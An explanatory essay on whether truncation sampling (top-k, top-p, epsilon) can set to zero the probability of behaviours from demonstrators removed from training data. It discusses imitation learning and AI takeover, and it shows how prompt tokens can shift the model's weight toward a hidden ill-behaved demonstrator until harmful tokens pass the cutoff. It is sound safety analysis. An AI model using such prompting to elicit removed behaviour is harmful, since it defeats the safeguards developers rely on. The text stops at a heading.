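# Truncation sampling as a way to restore zero probabilities in language model outputs

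## How truncation sampling sets token probabilities to zero

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability above zero to every possible next token (a piece of text), even one that would be absurd there. Truncation sampling methods set the probabilities of the least likely tokens to exactly zero, scale up the others so that they sum to one, and draw the next token from the tokens that remain. The best-known examples are top-k and top-p, which many text-generation tools offer as settings.

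Researchers developed these methods to get better prose, but the zeros might also help prevent unwanted outputs. A widely used model is sampled so often that even a one-in-a-million output is likely to appear eventually, and only a probability of zero rules it out. Someone who has removed certain authors from a model's training data, so that the model won't learn to act like them, might therefore hope that truncation can reduce any remaining chance of that behavior to zero.

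### Tokens and contexts

The pieces of text are called *tokens*. A token can be a whole word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a single character, and every token comes from a fixed list called the model's vocabulary. Common words tend to have their own token, while rare words tend to be split into several. *The difference between tokens and words* (2025) gives the example of " trumpet", which is one token, and " flugelhorn", which is four (" fl", "ug", "el" and "horn"); the leading spaces are part of the tokens. OpenAI's rule of thumb for English is that 100 tokens equal 75 words. According to a University of New Mexico tutorial, GPT-4's vocabulary has 100,277 tokens and a newer OpenAI vocabulary has 200,019.

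The text so far is the *context*. Generation is a loop. The model takes the context and computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, a separate routine draws one token at random according to those probabilities, and the token joins the context for the next round. The probability of a whole output is then the product of the probabilities at each step. In the notation of Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*,

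$$P_\theta(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{i=1}^{T}P_\theta(x_i\mid x_{<i}),$$

where $x_{<i}$ is the context before token $i$ and $\theta$ stands for the model's learned parameters.

Truncation happens after the model calculates the token probabilities and before a token is randomly drawn, so anyone who controls the draw can apply it without retraining the model. An output's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so it is zero only if at least one of them is zero.

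### Why softmax never gives a zero

The last stage of a standard language model works as follows, in the account of Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. The model turns the context into a list of numbers, the hidden state, and multiplies it by a matrix that has one row for each token. This gives each token a score (usually called a logit), which can be any real number, positive or negative. A function called *softmax* turns the scores $s_1,\dots,s_V$ into probabilities:

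$$p_i=\frac{\exp(s_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{V}\exp(s_j)}.$$

The exponential of a finite number is always positive, so the numerator and denominator are both positive and finite, and $p_i$ is positive for every token in every context. *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (Martins and Astudillo, 2016) lists this as a limitation of softmax and proposes a replacement partly to avoid it.

*Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) uses an example of three tokens with scores 3, 2 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are about 20.09, 7.39 and 1, which sum to 28.47, so the probabilities are roughly 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. To reduce the third token's probability to one in a million, its score would have to fall from 0 to about −10.5, and for one in a trillion, to about −24.3. Each further tenfold reduction lowers the required score by about 2.3, and a probability of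 zero would require a score of minus infinity.

(This holds in exact arithmetic. A computer that stores numbers in 32 bits will round an exponential to zero once the score is roughly 100 below the highest one. That is an accident of the number format, and it says nothing about which tokens belong in a context.)

Ji and colleagues show that softmax, with every score divided by $\lambda$, is the distribution $q$ that maximises the average score plus $\lambda$ times the entropy, which measures how spread out the distribution is. The entropy term contributes $-q\log q$ for each token, and the slope of that expression goes to infinity as $q$ approaches zero. Moving a small enough amount of probability onto a token that has none therefore always increases this objective, however low the token's score is, so the solution gives every token a positive probability.

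### Why training penalises zeros

Softmax never produces a probability of exactly zero, but it can produce probabilities small enough to ignore. Whether a model assigns probabilities that small depends on its training.

During training, the model computes probabilities for the next token in a real text. The loss, the number that training reduces, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, one in a hundred gives 4.6, and one in a million gives 13.8. As the probability approaches zero, the loss grows without limit. Kang and Hashimoto (2020) point out in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation* that if a model gives zero probability to even one reference text, meaning one of the human-written outputs it should reproduce, its overall loss is infinite, however well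 it does on the others.

That explains why a model must not give zero to a token that *does* occur. It doesn't yet explain why tokens that never occur should keep any noticeable probability, since no penalty ever falls on a zero there. The answer lies in the gradient, the quantity that determines how far each training step moves each score. Martins and Astudillo give it for this loss $L$ (the result is an old one):

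$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j}=\begin{cases}p_j-1 & \text{if token } j \text{ came next},\\ p_j & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Training moves scores against the gradient, so the score of the token that came next rises in proportion to $1-p_j$, and every other score falls in proportion to its own token's probability. When a token's probability is one in a million, each decrease in its score is a millionth the size of the increase that a single appearance would produce. The increases and decreases balance on average when the token's probability equals its frequency in that context. If the token never appears in that context, its probability keeps falling, but more and more slowly.

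For a rough estimate of how slowly a token's probability $p$ falls, suppose each training step lowers the token's score by exactly $p$ and leaves the other scores alone. Then $1/p$ grows by about one per step. Going from one in a hundred to one in a million takes nearly a million steps, all in the same context, and most contexts never occur twice. Real networks share parameters between contexts, so scores don't move independently and the true rate can be much faster or slower. But the downward push on the token's score still weakens as $p$ shrinks.

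At each position, the training data contains only the token that came next, not the full set of tokens that could have. Finlayson and colleagues note that the training loss therefore uses the observed token in place of the unknown true distribution, as if that token had probability one. As a result, a good continuation that happened not to appear produces the same gradient as one that nobody would write.

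Older n-gram language models assigned zero probability too often. An n-gram model estimates the probability of a word by counting how often it followed the previous few words, so any continuation it hasn't counted gets zero. Hewitt, in a blog post also called *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, points out that a single unseen sequence in the test text then makes the measured error infinite. The standard remedy was *smoothing*, which spreads a little probability over all words. Hewitt and colleagues argue that neural models end up smoothed too, without anyone adding it deliberately. One reason they offer is that large models mostly pass through their training text only once, so each step uses new text in which an unexpected token could appear. On this view, truncation is *desmoothing*, because it estimates which tokens had nonzero probability before the smoothing and removes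 the others.

Hewitt distinguishes smoothing from generalisation, which also puts probability on unseen tokens. A neural model that has seen "house" in some context will give "home" a fair probability there too, because it represents the two words similarly. Desmoothing is supposed to preserve this generalisation. The distinction is sensible for prose but less suitable when the unseen token belongs to a behaviour that someone deliberately removed, because the model may have generalised back to that behaviour from related text, with a probability well above the level of smoothing noise.

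### The truncation formula

Every truncation rule starts from the model's distribution in the current context and picks an *allowed set* $A$ of tokens to keep. Write $p_i$, as before, for the model's probability of token $i$, and $p'_i$ for its probability after truncation. In the definition that Hewitt and colleagues give,

$$p'_i=\frac{p_i}{Z}\ \text{ for each token } i \text{ in } A,\qquad p'_i=0\ \text{ for every other token},\qquad\text{where } Z=\sum_{j\in A}p_j.$$

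The number $Z$ is the total probability that the model gave to the allowed set. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Truncation Samplers Are Nested*, call it the *retained mass*. Dividing the allowed tokens' probabilities by $Z$ makes them sum to one.

In this example, the vocabulary has five tokens, the context is "She poured the coffee into the", and the rule keeps the three most likely tokens. The probabilities are invented. The discussion of temperature below uses the last column.

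| Token | Model's probability | After truncation | Temperature 2, no truncation |
|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 0.60 | 0.632 | 0.410 |
| mug | 0.25 | 0.263 | 0.264 |
| sink | 0.10 | 0.105 | 0.167 |
| flask | 0.04 | 0 | 0.106 |
| senate | 0.01 | 0 | 0.053 |

Here $Z=0.60+0.25+0.10=0.95$, so the probability of "cup" rises from 0.60 to $0.60/0.95=0.632$. Each kept token's probability is multiplied by the same factor, about 1.05, so "cup" is still 2.4 times as likely as "mug". Truncation sets the probability of "Senate" to zero, as intended, but it does the same to "flask", even though people do pour coffee into flasks. A rule that kept four tokens would have kept "flask", with $Z=0.99$. The formula doesn't determine which allowed set is right.

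Truncation raises the probability of the tokens it keeps, including any unwanted ones. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) object that top-k keeps inappropriate candidates when $k$ is too large for the context, and that rescaling then makes them more likely.

Software usually produces the zero indirectly. The code that Hewitt published overwrites the score of each rejected token with $-10^{15}$ and then applies softmax. The exponential of that number is positive but far too small for a computer to store, so it rounds to zero. Softmax also divides by $Z$ in the same step.

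### Temperature

Most systems have a second control over the draw, the *temperature* $T$. It divides every score by $T$ before softmax, which is the same as raising every probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling:

$$p_i^{(T)}=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

At $T=1$ the probabilities do not change. At $T=2$ the formula takes square roots, so the five probabilities in the table become 0.775, 0.5, 0.316, 0.2 and 0.1. Dividing these by their sum, 1.891, gives the last column. The probability of "senate" rises from one in a hundred to about one in nineteen. A temperature below 1 instead concentrates probability on the most likely tokens. At $T=0.5$ the probability of "senate" falls to about 0.0002.

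That is small but not zero, and no positive temperature will make it zero, because a positive number raised to any power is still positive. All the probability lands on the top token only in the limit as $T$ goes to zero (assuming there is no tie). This limit is called greedy decoding, and it is equivalent to truncation that allows only one token.

### From better prose to removed demonstrators

Top-k sampling came into use with Fan, Lewis and Dauphin's *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation* (2018), which drew each word of a story from the 10 most likely because very unlikely words can derail what follows. Holtzman and colleagues introduced nucleus sampling, or top-p, in 2019, and Hewitt and colleagues added epsilon and eta sampling in 2022. Top-k, nucleus, epsilon and eta sampling were all meant to improve text quality, not safety. Khanbayov and Kurban now count roughly a dozen truncation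 rules in use.

Holtzman and colleagues blamed incoherent output on an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens that are individually improbable but have too much probability in total. If 50,000 tokens each have a one-in-a-million chance of being drawn, one draw in twenty will select one of them on average. To reduce incoherence, a truncation rule only has to remove most of the tail most of the time, because an occasional odd word does little harm to a story.

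Excluding a behaviour is a stricter task. A model's *demonstrators* are the people and sources whose text it learns to imitate. Suppose some of them do harmful things, such as writing fraudulent emails or instructions for sabotage, and the developers remove all of their text and train on the rest. The *true distribution* is then the distribution of what the remaining demonstrators would write in a given context, and its *support* is the set of tokens with probability greater than zero. Finlayson and colleagues concede that for natural language it isn't entirely clear what a "true" distribution is. If none of the remaining demonstrators would ever take the harmful step, the tokens that carry it out have a true probability of zero and so lie outside the support.

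The trained model still gives the removed demonstrators' behaviour a positive probability, because softmax never outputs exactly zero and training can only weakly shrink that probability. Truncation can set it to zero if, in every context that matters, the cutoff is above the probabilities of the harmful tokens and below those of as many as possible of the tokens that the remaining demonstrators would write. The question is whether any rule can find such a cutoff from the model's probabilities alone.

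## Stating which behaviours should be impossible once some demonstrators are removed

Choosing a cutoff requires first stating what the remaining demonstrators would never do, and why a model of them shouldn't do it either. Cohen and Hutter (2025) make this kind of argument about humanity as a whole in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They consider an *imitation learner*, a system that learns to predict what a person would do next and then does it. A language model that learned from human text and writes by sampling one token at a time is an imitation learner.

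Their argument has two premises: no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people who did would accept human extinction. The second is harder to check, since nobody has been in that position. An AI that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a human on both counts. An advanced imitation learner will probably imitate humans well, so it probably won't do this. The argument doesn't require the AI to have good values, only to resemble the people it learned from.

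Most of the paper answers six arguments to the contrary. One, from David Krueger, is that "accomplish X optimally" may be a simpler description of some human actions than "accomplish X as a human would", so a learner might adopt the optimal version and go far beyond anything a human would do. Cohen and Hutter reply that a predictor has to fit its whole dataset, and that a model that acts like a human in most contexts and like a perfect optimiser in a few would be a cumbersome way to fit it.

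### What the argument assumes about the learner

The weak point is the word "well". Training rewards a model for giving high probability to what people did, and it hardly checks where the rest of the probability goes. Suppose a model puts a total probability of $\varepsilon$ on tokens outside the true support and is otherwise perfect, so that every other token has $1-\varepsilon$ times its true probability. The usual measure of error is the KL divergence, which is the average extra loss from using one distribution to predict samples from another. In the direction that training minimises, it is

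$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{true}\,\|\,\text{model})=\sum_x p_{\text{true}}(x)\ln\frac{p_{\text{true}}(x)}{p_{\text{model}}(x)}=-\ln(1-\varepsilon)\approx\varepsilon.$$

It is infinite in the other direction for any $\varepsilon$ above zero, because the model sometimes produces tokens that the true distribution never does. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) use a two-outcome version of this example to show that a small error in the first direction puts no limit on the error in the second.

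With $\varepsilon$ at one in a million, the loss is a millionth of a nat above the best possible, too small to notice in a training run. But about a thousand of every billion sampled tokens would lie outside the support. This is acceptable for Cohen and Hutter's argument, because they claim only that extinction is very unlikely, and taking over the world would require a long run of actions that no human takes. It is a bigger problem for preventing fraudulent emails, which require far fewer such actions.

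New situations are a further problem, even for an ideal learner. Cohen and colleagues study a Bayesian imitator, which weighs every computable hypothesis about how the demonstrator acts. Each hypothesis has a twin that makes identical predictions until some unprecedented event, then switches to different behaviour. Data gathered before that event fit both equally well, so they can't lower the twin's weight relative to the original's. The twin has less weight only because the imitator initially favours simpler hypotheses, and its weight is still at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the original's, where $\Delta$ is the number of extra bits needed to describe the switch. If the switch takes 20 bits, the twin keeps at least about a millionth of the original's weight. The imitator therefore gives some probability to actions that the demonstrator would never take, because the data don't rule them out.

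Nobody can run this ideal imitator, and the paper concedes that it is unrealistic. Still, it suggests that more data and better learning won't produce zeros by themselves. (Cohen and colleagues would replace it with a cautious imitator that asks for help when it is unsure, of the sort that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, proposed.)

### Imitating a chosen subset of people

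No human has taken over the world, so Cohen and Hutter's case doesn't require removing any demonstrators. Ruling out fraud or sabotage would, since some people do commit them. The argument still seems to carry over, because a good enough imitator trained only on people who never do X won't do X either. I think there are a few reasons for doubt, though.

Finite data can't prove that the remaining demonstrators would never do X. If they had a million opportunities and took none, the true rate could still be as high as about three in a million (at 95% confidence). Someone therefore has to stipulate that the probability is zero, based on who the remaining demonstrators are.

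The demonstrators' abilities also matter. Cohen and Hutter point out that a novelist can describe a superintelligence taking over a fictional world but can't write a plan that would work in the real one, because no human knows how. Many honest people, however, know how to write a fraudulent email, and some do so for a crime novel or a training course for bank staff. The list of impossible behaviours therefore has to specify contexts. The email's text is in the support when the context is a course on spotting scams, but not when it is a request to deceive a particular pensioner.

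Finally, even if no demonstrator does X, a model of all of them together still might. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that imitating humans may not keep an AI at human level, since it could combine greater speed and better search with more knowledge than any single person has. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a model that predicts humans could produce outputs that no human it has seen could, for instance by predicting what more capable future humans would write.

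### The data as a mixture of demonstrators

Let $w_d$ be the share of the training text that demonstrator $d$ wrote, and let $P_d(x\mid c)$ be the probability that $d$ writes token $x$ next in context $c$. The distribution of the data is then

$$P(x\mid c)=\sum_d w_d(c)\,P_d(x\mid c),\qquad w_d(c)=\frac{w_d\,P_d(c)}{\sum_e w_e\,P_e(c)},$$

where $P_d(c)$ is the probability that $d$ would have written the text so far. The context-dependent weight $w_d(c)$ is simply the probability that $d$ is the author, given that text. It follows from Bayes' rule: prior weight times how likely that person was to write the context, rescaled so that the weights sum to one.

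*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also describes training data as the work of experts whose weights depend on the input. Lawyers are more likely than other people to comment on a question of law, so they carry more weight there. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) sorts the sources of a model's training data into a well-behaved and an ill-behaved group, and treats the model as a mixture of the two whose weights change with the prompt.

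The formula describes the data, and a network trained on the data needn't compute anything like it, but networks in small experiments come close. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, trained small transformers (the usual type of network in language models) on rolls of loaded dice. Each sequence came from one die, and the model had to infer which one from the rolls. They found a vector for each die inside the trained network. The network's hidden state was roughly a weighted average of these vectors, with weights close to the Bayesian ones.

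Removing a demonstrator sets $w_d$ to zero and scales up the other weights. This makes $w_d(c)$ zero in every context that a remaining demonstrator could have written. In a context that none of them would have written, every weight becomes zero divided by zero, so the formula is undefined. Such contexts are not rare, because users can type whatever they like. The sensible fix is to take the context as given and ask what each remaining demonstrator would write next.

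That fix leaves two versions of the support. For tokens, $x$ is in the support if *some* remaining demonstrator would write it next, given the text so far. For whole outputs, an output is in the support only if a *single* remaining demonstrator would write all of it. Every output that passes the second test also passes the first at each token, but an output can pass the first at each token and still fail the second.

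### Three kinds of removed behaviour

Some of what the removed demonstrators wrote survives only as **smoothing noise**, the small probability that training never quite eliminates. Suppose a fraudster used an invented web address that appears nowhere else. Once that text is removed, nothing in the remaining data makes the address likely, so the tokens that spell it out have only this small probability. No remaining person would write them, so they lie outside the support at the level of tokens. A cutoff suits this case best because the unwanted tokens are among the least likely.

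**Generalised behaviour** is also outside the support at the token level, but the model can give it a lot of probability. Abreu and colleagues measured a harmless version. They built a network of facts about fictional entities, divided it into clusters, and gave each simulated expert one cluster. They trained a billion-parameter language model on sentences the experts wrote. Each test question combined two facts from different clusters, so no expert could answer it and no training sentence contained the answer. The model answered 34% correctly, compared with 20% for a baseline using simple co-occurrence.

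That is a modest improvement. But when greedy decoding produces such an answer, each token in it is the most probable one at its position, and the usual truncation rules always keep the most probable token. Raising the cutoff would remove legitimate alternatives before it removed the answer.

In the dice experiments by Yan and colleagues, models could often predict a die that wasn't in their training set, using statistics of the rolls in the context. Only models trained on enough different dice could do this. Leaving one die out of a varied training set therefore doesn't stop a model from imitating it once the context contains enough of its rolls. The same may not be true of a removed author of text, since an author is much more complicated than a die.

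**Combined behaviour** consists of steps that the remaining demonstrators also take. For example, one designs letters in the style of a bank, another collects public contact details for a newspaper story, and a third registers domain names. If none of them would do all three against one target, the whole output is outside the support, even though every token passes the token-level test.

Abreu and colleagues gave each of 100 simulated experts correct knowledge of only 20% of the facts, with different errors for each expert. With greedy decoding, the trained model answered over 80% of questions correctly. For ten facts chosen at random, a given expert knows all ten with probability $0.2^{10}$, or about one in ten million, while the model would get all ten right about one time in ten if its errors were independent. About twenty of the experts would give each of those correct answers. Greedy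 decoding is the strictest possible truncation, yet it made the unusual combination more likely than sampling at temperature 1, where accuracy stayed close to the experts' own 20%. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had earlier found a similar effect in chess, where a model trained on game transcripts sometimes played better than every player in its data, with the help of low-temperature sampling.

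When all ten answers appear in a single text, this is consistent with the product rule, under which an output has zero probability only if one of its tokens does. With exact weights, each correct answer reduces to zero the weight of every expert who would have got it wrong, until no remaining expert would give the next one. That next answer then has a true probability of zero, given everything before it. But many experts would give it if someone handed them the text, and a trained model with approximate weights may not rate it as unlikely. If the ten answers are in ten separate conversations, none of them has a true probability of zero.

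Whether a behaviour counts as generalised or combined can also depend on how the model produces it. When the model in the two-fact test wrote out the linking entity before answering, its accuracy rose from 34% to over 60%. Each sentence was then a single fact that some expert knew, so the same answer became a combination of permitted steps.

### Using truncation in place of removal

It would be convenient to keep every demonstrator in the training data and rely on the cutoff to exclude the unwanted ones. Suppose a demonstrator with a weight of 0.1% writes a harmful token with probability 0.2 in a context where no other demonstrator would write it. The token's overall probability is $0.001\times0.2=0.0002$, so a cutoff of 0.0003 removes it.

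Now suppose the text continues with five tokens that are each four times as likely to come from this demonstrator as from the others, and that the harmful token could come next at any point. Each of the five tokens multiplies the odds that this demonstrator is the author by four:

| Tokens of evidence | Demonstrator's weight | Harmful token's probability | Cutoff of 0.0003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.0002 | drops it |
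| 1 | 0.4% | 0.0008 | keeps it |
| 2 | 1.6% | 0.003 | keeps it |
| 3 | 6.0% | 0.012 | keeps it |
| 4 | 20% | 0.041 | keeps it |
| 5 | 51% | 0.10 | keeps it |

After five tokens the odds have grown by a factor of $4^5=1024$, and the harmful token has a one-in-ten chance of coming next. But the cutoff failed much earlier, because the harmful token gets through once the weight rises from 0.1% to 0.15%, and a single token that is about 1.5 times as likely from this demonstrator can raise it that far.

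The five tokens can be harmless and common. If this demonstrator produces a token with probability 0.4 and everyone else produces it with probability 0.1, its overall probability starts at about 0.1, so the cutoff keeps it. A user can also put such tokens in the prompt, where truncation doesn't apply.

Making the starting weight smaller helps little. With a weight of one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the harmful token passes the cutoff after six of these tokens instead of one. To be safe in every context, the cutoff would have to exceed 0.2, which would also remove much of what anyone might legitimately write. Wolf and colleagues prove more generally that if a model contains an ill-behaved component with any positive weight, and that component differs enough from the rest, then some prompt makes the model behave about as badly as the component does.

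Real models probably accumulate evidence more slowly than the table assumes. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave language models up to 128 examples of a persona answering yes-or-no questions. Some personas had psychopathic or narcissistic traits that the models rarely show by default. They modelled the log-odds of the persona as the sum of a prior term and an evidence term, as in Bayes' rule, but the evidence term grew in proportion to $N^{1-\alpha}$ rather than $N$, where $N$ is the number of examples and $\alpha$ was fitted to the data. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the models' held-out behaviour. As examples were added, the persona's effect was small at first, then rose quickly and levelled off.

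Their examples are whole questions and answers, so the result doesn't transfer directly to single tokens. If $\alpha=0.5$, for illustration, five tokens count as only $\sqrt5\approx2.2$. The demonstrator's weight then reaches about 2.2% instead of 51%, and the harmful token's probability is about 0.004, still more than ten times the cutoff. It would take 25 tokens to have the effect that five had before.

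If the prior weight is exactly zero, all of these multiplications give zero, which is the advantage of removal over truncation alone. This advantage depends on removing *all* of the demonstrator's text. If a filter misses some of it, the remainder still has a positive weight, which the context can increase in the same way. A later section covers experiments on filtering.

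## Deriving a cutoff from the smoothing model

Even if a filter catches all of the removed demonstrators' text, the trained model still gives their tokens a little probability, so a cutoff must be at least that high to exclude them. Hewitt and colleagues assume a formula for the noise and use it to calculate a cutoff that is high enough. They don't discuss removed demonstrators, but their calculation covers any token outside the support.

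### The smoothing model

In context $c$, the model's distribution $P_\theta$ is, by assumption, a weighted average of the true distribution $P^*$ and a noise distribution $Q$:

$$P_\theta(x\mid c)=\lambda_c\,P^*(x\mid c)+(1-\lambda_c)\,Q(x\mid c).$$

A token drawn from this mixture comes from the true distribution with probability $\lambda_c$, and otherwise from the noise.

The equation alone rules out very little, because any model with no zero probabilities satisfies it for a small enough $\lambda_c$. The content is in the assumptions about $Q$ and $\lambda_c$. The noise is close to uniform: with $V$ tokens in the vocabulary, every $Q(x\mid c)$ lies between $(1-\kappa)/V$ and $(1+\kappa)/V$, for some small constant $\kappa$. (Their symbol for $\kappa$ is $\delta$.) There is also a limit on the amount of noise, since $\lambda_c$ never falls below a constant $\bar\lambda$, for which they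 suggest a value such as 0.8. Finally, the limit tightens as the true distribution spreads out:

$$1-\lambda_c\le\frac{V\alpha\,e^{-h}}{1+\kappa},$$

where $h$ is the entropy of $P^*$ in that context and $\alpha$ is another constant. The quantity $e^{-h}$ is the probability that each token would have in a uniform distribution of entropy $h$. A context with 100 equally likely continuations, for example, has $h\approx4.6$ and $e^{-h}=0.01$.

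Hewitt and colleagues say the assumption about entropy is probably their most tenuous. They defend it by analogy with n-gram counts. A count-based model that gives each of $k$ continuations a probability of $1/k$ must have seen the context at least $k$ times, so a spread-out estimate rests on more data. They add that the contexts with the highest entropy, such as a text that so far contains only "The", have exceptionally many examples.

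### Two bounds on an off-support token

If a token is outside the support, $P^*(x\mid c)=0$ and all of its probability is noise. The limits on $Q$ and $\lambda_c$ then give

$$P_\theta(x\mid c)=(1-\lambda_c)\,Q(x\mid c)\le\frac{(1-\bar\lambda)(1+\kappa)}{V}.$$

The entropy assumption gives a second bound on the same quantity:

$$P_\theta(x\mid c)\le\frac{V\alpha\,e^{-h}}{1+\kappa}\times\frac{1+\kappa}{V}=\alpha\,e^{-h}.$$

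Both bounds hold, so an off-support token can't exceed the smaller of them,

$$\eta^*=\min\!\left(\frac{(1-\bar\lambda)(1+\kappa)}{V},\ \alpha\,e^{-h}\right).$$

A rule that keeps only tokens with probability above $\eta^*$ therefore drops every off-support token in every context, and nobody has to know which tokens those are. (The prose around these formulas in the paper has two slips. It limits the noise to $\bar\lambda$ of the distribution where it should be $1-\bar\lambda$, and it has $\lambda$ falling at high entropy where it should rise. The formulas are right.)

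Either bound is enough to exclude tokens outside the true support. Taking the smaller one only spares more true tokens, so someone whose aim is exclusion can use the first bound alone. It makes sense to leave out the second because it depends on the weakest assumption and requires the entropy of the true distribution, which isn't available.

In practice, Hewitt and colleagues use the model's entropy in place of the true entropy $h$. Under their assumptions, noise almost always makes the model's entropy larger. Suppose only one token can truly come next, so that $h=0$, and 20% of the model's distribution is uniform noise over 50,257 tokens. The model's entropy is then about 2.7 nats, which makes the computed value of $\alpha e^{-h}$ about 14 times too low. When $\alpha e^{-h}$ is the smaller of the two bounds, this error can make the cutoff too low to remove the noise.

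### Two ways for a cutoff to be wrong

A cutoff can remove tokens that the true distribution allows, or it can keep tokens that it doesn't. Hewitt and colleagues measure the two errors separately and then add them with weights. With $S$ for the support, $A$ for the allowed set and $P_{\text{trunc}}$ for the distribution after truncation, the error in one context is

$$\beta_{\text{var}}\sum_{x\in S,\ x\notin A}P^*(x)\;+\;\beta_{\text{sup}}\sum_{x\notin S,\ x\in A}P_{\text{trunc}}(x).$$

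The first sum is the true mass lost, and the second is the off-support mass kept. (Equation 4 in the paper omits the complement sign in the second sum, which would penalise keeping *correct* tokens. Equation 15, in the appendix, has it right.)

The coffee example from the first section fits the smoothing model exactly if uniform noise makes up 5% of the distribution. Each of the five tokens then gets 0.01 from noise, which is the entire probability of "senate". The true probabilities of "cup", "mug", "sink" and "flask" are 0.621, 0.253, 0.095 and 0.032.

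| Keep tokens above | Tokens kept | True mass lost | Off-support mass kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | all five | 0 | 0.010 |
| 0.01 | cup, mug, sink, flask | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | cup, mug, sink | 0.032 | 0 |
| 0.2 | cup, mug | 0.126 | 0 |

Someone who wants to exclude a behaviour would make $\beta_{\text{sup}}$ far larger than $\beta_{\text{var}}$, and $\eta^*$ solves the problem under that weighting. It is the lowest cutoff that removes every off-support token, and so brings the second sum to zero, in every context the assumptions permit.

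### How one noise token spoils the text after it

To show why off-support tokens matter, Hewitt and colleagues trained a 5-gram model, which predicts each token from the four before it, on 10,000 documents from the Pile, a public text collection. They sampled from it with and without uniform smoothing. The unsmoothed sample, about a flight controller for a quadcopter, reads well from phrase to phrase but drifts off its subject. The smoothed sample begins as a plausible medical description and then turns into unrelated fragments, including "Volvo" and "prostate".

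The collapse happens because once the model draws a token from outside the support, the recent history contains a sequence that never occurred in training. The model then has no counts for what comes next, so the smoothing alone determines the next token. That token is random too, so the next history is also absent from the training data.

They print only one short excerpt of each kind and don't report the strength of the smoothing, so the excerpts illustrate the effect but don't measure it. Neural models are also less brittle, since they don't need to have seen the exact history before. But the risk grows with length. If noise makes up 1% of the distribution at each step, a 100-token text has a 63% chance of containing at least one token drawn from the noise. For removed demonstrators, the worry is undetermined behavior rather than nonsense. The first off-support token puts the model in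 a context that no remaining demonstrator would have written, where the data no longer determine what should come next.

### Rare true tokens can fall below the cutoff

Every token with a model probability above $\eta^*$ is in the support, but the support can also include tokens below that cutoff. Appendix A.2 of the paper, in arguing that a higher cutoff would be needlessly strict, states that every token in the support has a model probability of at least $\eta^*$. The assumptions don't imply this, and Section 3.3 in effect denies it by pointing out that a token's true probability can be arbitrarily close to zero, so only a rule that keeps the whole vocabulary is certain to keep the whole support.

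Take GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, with $\bar\lambda=0.8$ and $\kappa=0.1$. The first bound is then

$$\frac{0.2\times1.1}{50{,}257}\approx4.4\times10^{-6},$$

or 4.4 in a million. In a context with the full 20% of noise, a true token gets at least 3.6 in a million from noise alone, and it can still miss the cutoff if its true probability is below about one in a million. In a context with only 1% of noise, the noise contributes almost nothing, and the cutoff can drop any token whose true probability is below about 4.2 in a million. Cleaner contexts therefore lose more true tokens, because the cutoff allows for the noisiest context there could be. The claim in the appendix would hold for this bound if the noise were exactly uniform and equally strong everywhere, as in the coffee example.

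Losing a one-in-a-million continuation does little harm in any single context, but truncating a real model's output may lose more than this. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022) reports that language models underestimate rare sequences without overestimating common ones to match, which would push more legitimate text towards the cutoff. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026), which is about tokens that human writers choose and truncation rules exclude, points out that even an accurate model can have more acceptable continuations than a rule retains. For instance, if more than $k$ tokens are acceptable, top-k has to drop some of them.

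### Derived and tuned cutoffs

Hewitt and colleagues don't know $\bar\lambda$ or $\kappa$ for any real model, so they searched for the fixed cutoff, epsilon, that gave the best score on MAUVE, a measure of how closely a set of generated texts resembles a set of human ones. The best values were 0.0006 for GPT-2 small, 0.0009 for medium, and 0.0003 for large and XL, which are roughly 70 to 200 times the derived value of 4.4 in a million.

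A poor guess for $\bar\lambda$ can't explain the gap. Even if noise made up the entire distribution, the bound would be $1.1/50{,}257$, or about 22 in a million, and the tuned cutoffs would still be 14 to 41 times higher. For the bound to reach 0.0003 with noise making up at most 20% of the distribution, some tokens would need a noise probability about 75 times the uniform value.

So the gap might mean that the noise is far from uniform. It might also mean that text scores better when truncation removes unusual but legitimate tokens along with the noise. This is quite plausible, since MAUVE doesn't check whether a token was in the support. A third possible explanation is the search range. Hewitt and colleagues chose it so that truncation would change the distribution about as much as typical top-p settings do, and the lowest value they tried was 0.0001, about 23 times the derived cutoff.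 Their search could not have selected a value near the derived cutoff even if such a value had been the best.

For the same reasons, the gap is not a safety factor of 70 or more. If the noise is nearly uniform, a cutoff of 0.0003 excludes all of it, but so would a cutoff 70 times lower, and raising the cutoff from there to 0.0003 only removes true tokens. If the noise isn't nearly uniform, the derivation gives no cutoff to compare with 0.0003.

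The higher cutoff also has the drawback of limiting how many tokens can be kept. Probabilities sum to one, so fewer than $1/\epsilon$ tokens can exceed a cutoff of $\epsilon$, which means at most 3,333 tokens at 0.0003 and 1,111 at 0.0009. By comparison, top-p keeps over ten thousand of GPT-2's tokens when the text so far is only "The". At a cutoff of 4.4 in a million, the limit is far larger than the vocabulary, so the limit has no effect.

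### Whether the noise is close to uniform

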